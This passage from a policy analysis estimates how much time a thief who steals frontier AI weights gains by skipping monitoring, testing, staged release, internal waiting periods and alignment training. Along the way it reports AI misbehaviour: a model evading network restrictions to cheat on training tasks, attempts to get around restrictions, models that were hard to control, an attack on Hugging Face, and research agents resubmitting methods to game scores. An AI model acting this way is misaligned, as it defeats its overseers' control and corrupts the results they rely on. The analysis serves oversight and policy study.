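Anthropic's automated monitoring found such attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. But a thief who ran a thousand copies, each producing a thousand outputs, could face up to a hundred attempts. Without monitoring, the thief would learn about them only from the damage they caused. A thief who wants automated researchers therefore can't easily skip monitoring them, but can build a cruder system than the developer's.

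### Outside testing and staged release

Outside testers look for faults the developer has missed. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several groups, including government organisations, to test for risks involving computer attacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. One company, Andon Labs, told early versions to pursue a single goal in a competitive setting, and found them more aggressive than earlier Claude models. A thief can't send a stolen model to Andon Labs, so the thief loses this independent check.

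Governments can also hold up a release, but a thief can ignore their orders and requests. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* describes the Trump administration debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw the two models on 12 June and allowed them back on 1 July. An executive order from the same month also called for a voluntary system that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release.

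Staged release means giving a model to a few users before everyone else. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced it would offer Mythos Preview only to partners that maintain important software, and only for defensive security work. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first.

Someone who stole Mythos Preview to attack computers would gain a real advantage over the public by ignoring this restriction, since most potential victims could not use the model to find the flaws in their own systems. Ignoring it would not put the thief ahead of Anthropic in building the next model.

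### Who waits for a public release?

Anthropic's staff first got access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the restricted release. Skipping those six weeks would not help a thief build the next model before Anthropic, because Anthropic was already using the model then and would have kept using it however long the public had to wait.

Internal use matters because developers now depend on their models to build new ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, but an estimate by METR measures progress more directly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help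 from AI.

The gap between internal and public use may be widening. Axios reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to control in internal tests. Employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Anthropic has recently paused general releases of new frontier models, and OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

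If a company never released its strongest model, a thief would still gain no research time from the indefinite delay, but the model would be a more valuable target because nobody outside the company could buy anything as good. The thief would also get a model that its own developer had found hard to control. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and the same is true of a model in a thief's data centre.

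Preparing a release can still slow research indirectly, because it occupies staff who could be running experiments. But until the model is released, no chips are needed to serve it to customers, which leaves more for research. The net effect could go either way and is probably small compared with the effect of a rule that stops researchers from using the model.

### Gates on internal use

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new version as soon as checks during training suggested it was ready. In February 2026, it added a 24-hour review, in which a team ran about a dozen sets of tests at once, including running the model on a week's worth of real requests from the company's programming agents. The team found no sign of consistent hidden goals, and Anthropic approved wider use.

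The most concerning behaviour appeared only after the testing period. Anthropic attributes this partly to the period being short, which led testers to concentrate on obvious failures. The behaviour was also rare and tended to occur in long sessions, which the automated tests imitated poorly. Longer testing would have taken more research time but might have found more problems.

Anthropic has since pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times. It has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly meant to give the company time to secure its weights and improve alignment. During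 the delay, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

A good part of that delay therefore went into making theft harder. A thief can skip this work and still have a useful model. But a state that stole a frontier model would probably want to stop other states from stealing it, so it might have to do some of the same work.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced a waiting period. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can still use it for other purposes, such as safety research, so the waiting period depends on Anthropic's own judgement of which research counts. The company calls it an experiment.

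Amodei (2026) wants the law to require much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposes legislation based on five principles, one of which is a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Under this limit, a much stronger model could not help improve later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei would also require risk assessments before training or internal use, and would let the government block the training or the use. These powers could delay a developer's research much longer than any fixed wait.

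The forum user annawang (2026) makes a more detailed proposal in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact set of weights. The company could then use those weights internally only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. The developer could continue training the model in the meantime. In this version the wait produces information, because the developer has to keep the model for testing until the period ends.

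### What a waiting period costs in research

A 60-day wait doesn't delay research by 60 days, because the developer's staff keep working with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one. In a wait of W days, the staff get through as much work as they would have done in W/s days with the new model. The loss is

$$L=W\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

If the new model would make research 25% faster, s is 1.25. A 14-day wait then sets research back 2.8 days, a 60-day wait 12 days, and a 90-day wait 18 days. If the model would double the speed of research, the same waits set research back 7, 30 and 45 days.

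These losses are for a single new model. They add up if each model helps to build the next and the developer waits before using each one. A developer that waits 60 days before using each of ten successive models would lose 120 days in total, if each model is 25% faster than the last and takes more than 60 days to develop.

Two analyses calculate the delay with a more elaborate model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development: *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Lifland's figures are medians, and the later milestone is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

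| Gate | Status | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to the later milestone (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each model | Anthropic has adopted it as an experiment | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each model | Lower end of Amodei's proposal | about 2 months | about 3.5 months | 126 days |
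| 90-day wait for each model | Upper end of Amodei's proposal | about 2 months | about 5 months | not given |

Lifland gives a single figure of about two months for the whole range of 60 to 90 days. For the later milestone, Lifland gives a range of 3.5 to 5 months, which the table divides between the two ends. The two analyses roughly agree, but they use the same forecasting model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland also generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, and stresses that the uncertainty is wide.

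The six-week delay to pretraining has a much smaller effect. Lifland calculates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers went on working, so the run can start in January with whatever they learned in the meantime. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is probably right about the date of the next model, but the delay to research as a whole looks far shorter than six weeks.

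Critics consider the gates too weak. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, supposes that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and less than 84 days of research would be lost, so a thief who skipped the waits would gain little. A thief would gain much more by skipping waits long enough to satisfy the critics.

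According to Axios, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, puts the US lead over China at six to nine months. A 90-day wait would be a third to a half of that lead. This comparison exaggerates the danger, because research continues during the wait. The lead is also uncertain, since the same article cites a Stanford report suggesting that Chinese models have largely erased it.

The thief also gains more if the theft happens early in the wait before release. Someone who copies the weights on the first day of a 60-day wait, and has the chips to run them, can use the new model for research for two months while the developer relies on the old one. This advantage shrinks to nothing by the last day. A developer can therefore limit it by restricting access to the weights most tightly during the wait, when only the safety testers need to run the model.

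## Estimating the time a thief saves

After working out which steps a thief can leave out, an evaluator can estimate the time saved. For each step, take the time it adds to the schedule, multiply it by the share the thief can skip, and subtract the time the thief will later lose to failures that the step would have prevented. Over all steps this gives

$$S=\sum_i\left(t_i\,k_i-r_i\right)$$

where t is the time a step adds, k is the share of it that the thief can skip, and r is the later loss, called rework below. All times are in months. For a thief who wants automated researchers, the schedule runs from the end of pretraining to the first day the new model can work on research.

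Rework, r, is an average over the possible outcomes. If skipping a test creates a one-in-four chance of a failure that takes two months to fix, r is half a month, even though the thief will lose either no time or two months.

### Why parallel steps count for little

A step can take months of work and add almost nothing to the schedule if it runs alongside a longer one. Suppose reinforcement learning on reasoning takes four months, and a separate team spends three of those months writing refusal examples. The team's work doesn't delay the reinforcement learning, so if training on the examples then takes three days, a thief who leaves out refusals saves three days, or 0.1 months.

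Running tests in parallel also saves time. If Anthropic had run the dozen or so sets of tests in its 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview one after another, and each had needed the full day, the review would have taken nearly two weeks. In a later retrospective, Anthropic decided that it should also rehearse such tests on an earlier version of the model, to find faults in the tests during training, when fixing them causes no delay.

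However, savings from parallel steps don't always add up. If two ten-day tests run side by side, dropping one saves no time, but dropping both saves ten days. It is therefore safer to remove all the skippable steps from the schedule together and see how much earlier it ends. Parallel steps also use staff and chips, so skipping them may let a thief who is short of either speed up other steps.

### Leike's figures from 2022

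Jan Leike's estimates for OpenAI are a useful historical reference for t. According to *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the company had to collect prompts and example answers, fine-tune the model, collect comparisons, train reward models, run reinforcement learning, and then have people evaluate the result. Most steps took several attempts. The time fell from about nine months for GPT-3 to three by 2022, so roughly six of the first nine months went into things the company didn't have to build again.

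Leike's guess that the cost was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost shouldn't be applied to later models, because he thought most of the expense didn't depend on model size. A project that cost 10% of GPT-3's budget would cost only 1% of a budget ten times as large. But Leike expected developers to put bigger teams on more expensive models, so the share would fall less than that. A share of cost is also a poor guide to time, since a cheap step can still delay everything after it.

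Much has changed since then, so a thief today could need more or less time than Leike's three months. The GPT-3 pipeline had no reinforcement learning on reasoning, and a single run of that can now take weeks, not counting the experiments before it. Some developers have also added tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely. Leike warned that more capable models would eventually need new alignment techniques, because people would struggle to judge the models' work unaided. Other changes shorten the work, since anyone can download a complete post-training dataset and AI agents write much of the code.

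### A worked example

Suppose a thief has pretrained a successor to a stolen model and is deciding which of the developer's remaining steps to copy. All the numbers in this table are assumptions chosen to show the method.

| Step | Time added (assumed) | Share skippable (assumed) | Delays internal use? | Saving before rework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning and RLHF | 3 months | 0% | Yes | 0 |
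| Reasoning reinforcement learning | 4 months | 0% | Yes | 0 |
| Safety-specific training | 0.1 months | 100% | Yes | 0.1 months |
| Tests before internal use | 1 month | 80% | Yes | 0.8 months |
| Staged public release | 2 months | 100% | No | 0 |
| Total | 10.1 months | | | 0.9 months |

Counting only the skippable steps that delay internal use, the thief saves 0.9 months. The thief keeps a fifth of the tests because some of them, such as checks for made-up results, protect the thief's own research. If the thief later loses half a month to rework, which is also an assumption, the saving falls to 0.4 months, or about 12 days. Treating the whole schedule as safety work would overstate the saving as 10.1 months.

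Suppose the developer also waits two to three months before using a new model internally, as Amodei proposes for much stronger models. The thief can skip the wait, so the saving rises to between 2.4 and 3.4 months. Most of that saving comes from the wait, and very little from skipping the safety training.

These figures all describe how much sooner the thief can use the successor. The effect on research is smaller, as it is with a waiting period. If the successor makes research 25% faster, having it 0.4 months sooner is worth two to three days of research, and having it 2.4 to 3.4 months sooner is worth about two to three weeks.

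The example also overstates the time a thief saves by skipping the tests. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview took one day, and its current wait is 14 days. Adding the same three days of safety training, a thief would save about 18 days, before subtracting any time spent on rework. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time, which would raise this estimate.

### Which assumption matters most?

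The next table shows how many months the thief saves in the example without a waiting period when the two least certain numbers vary. A negative number means the thief would have finished sooner by running the tests.

| Share of tests skipped | No rework | 0.5 months | 1 month | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| 80% | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| 100% | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

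Rework affects the time saved more than the share of tests skipped does. The tests take a month, so skipping them can't save more than a month, but a serious failure can cause much more than a month of rework. The amount of rework also depends on the share skipped. A sensible thief drops the least useful tests first, so going from skipping 80% of the tests to skipping all of them probably adds more rework than going from 50% to 80%.

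Little public evidence exists on how long a failure delays a developer. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). ZURB's *Anthropic left Opus 4.6 live after it produced banned content*, a newsletter-style summary and not a strong source, reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models headed for deployment and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Two weeks happens to match the half month in the example, and the longer hold suggests that rework could take several times as long.

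OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its safeguards, but a thief might repair the immediate damage and carry on without pausing. The incident also happened at a company that runs tests, so it gives some idea of how long a failure can last but not of how many more failures a thief would have without testing.

Some failures would force even a reckless thief to repeat work. During training, Mythos Preview occasionally got around network restrictions and downloaded data that let it take shortcuts on its task. Anthropic saw successful attempts in about 0.01% of training episodes, or about 100 in every million, and each success could reward the model for cheating. A thief who noticed only after training would have to find the affected tasks, fix them and perhaps rerun part of the training.

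The zeros in the first two rows of the worked example could matter even more than rework. Instruction tuning, RLHF and reasoning reinforcement learning together take seven months. If the thief could skip a tenth of that work without losing anything important, the saving would rise from 0.4 to 1.1 months. At 30% it would be 2.5 months, as much as a long waiting period provides. The thief probably could skip some of this work, such as polishing the tone of replies for paying customers. An evaluator with limited time should therefore spend more of it measuring which parts of ordinary post-training the thief needs than timing refusal training more exactly.

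### A thief who only runs finished weights

In the example, a thief who copies a finished model and runs it gets the benefit of 7.1 months of post-training by taking the alignment along with the model, rather than by leaving it out. This benefit lasts only until the thief has to train a successor.

The thief may also get a head start over the developer. Suppose the thief copies the weights on the day training ends and needs half a month to get them running. If the developer tests the model for a month before using it internally, the thief can start half a month earlier. If the developer waits another two to three months, the head start grows to 2.5 to 3.5 months.

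### Could automated researchers do the work?

A thief who trains a successor might hope to use AI to shorten the seven months of useful post-training. The most relevant evidence is an August 2026 Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. It covered ten failures, including flattery, deception, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

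For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked side by side for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a way to retrain a small open model, train it for about 30 minutes on one chip and receive a score. It could see what the other agents had tried, but not the test questions. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved on each test:

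$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

If a model was honest in 50% of cases before training and 80% after, the method closed 60% of the gap to 100%. The overall score was a geometric mean across several tests, so a method that made no improvement on one test scored zero overall.

The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, with flattery the lowest and reward hacking the highest. In all ten cases the model also improved on another test the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

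For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best score came from about 150 attempts per failure, and some of those will have scored well by luck.

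The result is better evidence of what it costs to try many ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips used for training, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

A second experiment is closer to a thief's situation. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of a slightly stronger model, Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had received some supervised alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment work. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples, and training on it closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

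Sonnet 5 chose its data by repeatedly checking it against the same kind of audit that produced the final score, which probably makes its work look closer to the full process than it was. The study also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a thief would need to build a successor model.

Still, a thief with comparable systems could probably fix many known failures in days. The code and benchmarks are public, and someone who stole a finished frontier model could have it do the research. How efficiently it worked would hardly matter. In Leike's example, automated alignment work would normally cost 1% of a new system's development budget, and even a performance tax of 1,000% would raise that only to 11%.

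The failures that matter most for research may take longer to fix. The agents made the least progress on flattery, hiding uncertainty (39%) and making claims that a supplied source doesn't support (40%). All three would mislead a thief who relied on the model's reports. The agents did much better on deception and reward hacking, but those tests used fairly short scenarios, and a model can pass them and still cheat on a week-long project.

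The repairs also weakened instruction-following. An appendix by Chen and colleagues shows that scores for it fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The repairs still passed the study's check on general ability, which had too few test questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. A thief wants instruction-following more than almost anything else, and might use some of the time saved to restore it.

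This speed depends on testing each idea in half an hour. If a fault appears only after a model has worked for three days, testing 150 methods five at a time takes 90 days. The agents also need supervision. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, most of which were unchanged methods resubmitted to try to get a higher score by chance.

Automation would shorten the thief's schedule more than it would change the time saved by skipping safety work. If it cut instruction tuning and RLHF from three months to one, the total in the worked example would fall from 10.1 to 8.1 months. The saving would stay at 0.4 months, because the thief would do the tuning and RLHF anyway. The developer could use the same automation, so the thief would not necessarily catch up.

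### Common errors

Counting all post-training as safety work is the largest error in the example and accounts for seven of the 10.1 months. This error usually happens because the evaluator uses "alignment" broadly when adding up the developer's months, then narrowly, to mean refusals, when deciding that a thief can do without it.

Counting the delay before public release as time saved would wrongly add another two months to the estimate. A delay of that length is realistic. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* puts the gap between the end of Fable 5's training and its public release at more than two months, but also notes that work on a smarter version was already well underway. The error is obvious when a developer never releases a model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not plan to release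 Model 2, an internal model apparently stronger than Mythos, and was not slowing development broadly. Counting the release delay would mean that a thief who took Model 2 saved an unlimited amount of time.

Developers' documents can help an evaluator avoid this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, for example, lists alignment tests under internal deployment and protection against large-scale misuse under external deployment. Alignment tests can delay the company's research, while misuse protection mostly delays customers' access.

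Evaluators can also count one-time work as if it recurred for every model. By Leike's historical figures, a developer that aligned three models in a row would need nine months for the first and three for each of the others, or 15 months in total. Counting nine months for every model gives 27. A waiting period does recur with each model, so a thief who trains three successors can skip it three times.
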